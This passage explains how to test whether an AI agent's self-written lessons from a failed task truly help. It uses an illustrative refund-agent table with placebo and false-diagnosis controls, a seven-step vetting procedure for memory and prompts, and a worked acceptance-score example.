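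An agent can improve after reading an explanation because it got another try, because the text gave sound general advice or made it change its behaviour, or because the diagnosis was right. Only the last reason supports the diagnosis. The made-up results below show how a shop could tell these reasons apart by running its refund agent on 100 new cases in each condition.

| What the agent reads first | What the condition measures | Passes |
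|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A plain retry | 50 |
| "Work carefully and check every step." | General advice | 58 |
| A lesson about delivery dates | Any specific but irrelevant text | 52 |
| "You miscalculated the percentage. Check it twice." | A false diagnosis of this failure | 59 |
| "Open the policy now in force before calculating." | The proposed diagnosis | 81 |

If the shop tried only the first and fourth conditions, the lesson about arithmetic would seem to add 9 points. But general advice adds 8, so the claim about arithmetic adds almost nothing. The lesson about the policy beats every alternative, including a false diagnosis of the same failure. Liu and colleagues' experiment did not include a comparison with a false diagnosis.

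All conditions need the same number of attempts and the same information from the environment. The cases must also be new, so that a reflection can't succeed just by stating the original customer's refund.

Even this test tells us more about whether the advice helps than about why the original run failed. Finding the cause of that failure still requires replaying the run with the suspected cause changed and comparing the result with a placebo replay.

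### Admitting an explanation to memory or to a prompt

The evidence supports a fairly strict procedure for deciding what an agent may keep:

1. **Quote the evidence.** Each lesson should name the step it came from and quote the relevant words. A program can check that the quotation exists and that the lesson states the original task, which would have caught the tomato.
2. **Prefer signals from the environment.** Store the rejected action and the exact reply, such as an error message or a failed test, beside the explanation. If the environment returned only a fail, label the cause as a guess.
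3. **State when the lesson applies.** "Open the policy now in force" is wrong for a customer whose purchase the old policy still covers.
4. **Get a second opinion.** A different model should compare the lesson with several runs, including successful ones, and look for advice that repeats the original mistake.
5. **Test it on held-out tasks.** Compare the lesson with a plain retry and with a mismatched explanation of similar length. For an important lesson, add a false diagnosis of the same failure.
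6. **Check tasks the agent could already do.** A lesson can fix one group of cases and spoil another.
7. **Delete what does not help.** Decide beforehand how large a gain is enough, and test the lesson again when the documents, the tools or the model change.

The sixth step matters most for prompts, because the agent reads them on every task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, give an example in which rewriting a prompt after failures first raised accuracy from 74.1 to 88.9 percent. After 12 rounds, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2 percent. Their method gives each proposed prompt a score:

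score = improvement on failed cases − λ × loss on solved cases

The method accepts a new prompt only if its score is above zero. The test becomes stricter each round because λ, the weight on newly broken cases, starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per round. Suppose a new prompt adds a rule about policies that fixes 4 of 10 failed refunds but breaks 2 of 20 that used to pass. In the first round, its score is 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, so the method accepts it. If the rule broke 6 of the 20 instead, the score would be 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, and the method would reject the prompt.

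Held-out tests need a lot of runs. With 100 runs in each condition and a success rate near 50 percent, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7 points. An agent that writes a lesson after every failure can't test each one that thoroughly. The shop could test lessons in groups, split up a group that doesn't help, and save large individual tests for lessons the agent will use often.

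Until a lesson has passed, the agent can keep the quoted action and the environment's response without the explanation. It can also make some attempts without reading the memory, so that it has a chance to succeed where its explanation is wrong and the shop has plain retries for comparison. Deleting the lessons that fail should barely affect performance, since the unreviewed lessons in Zhu and colleagues' held-out test added only a tenth of a point.
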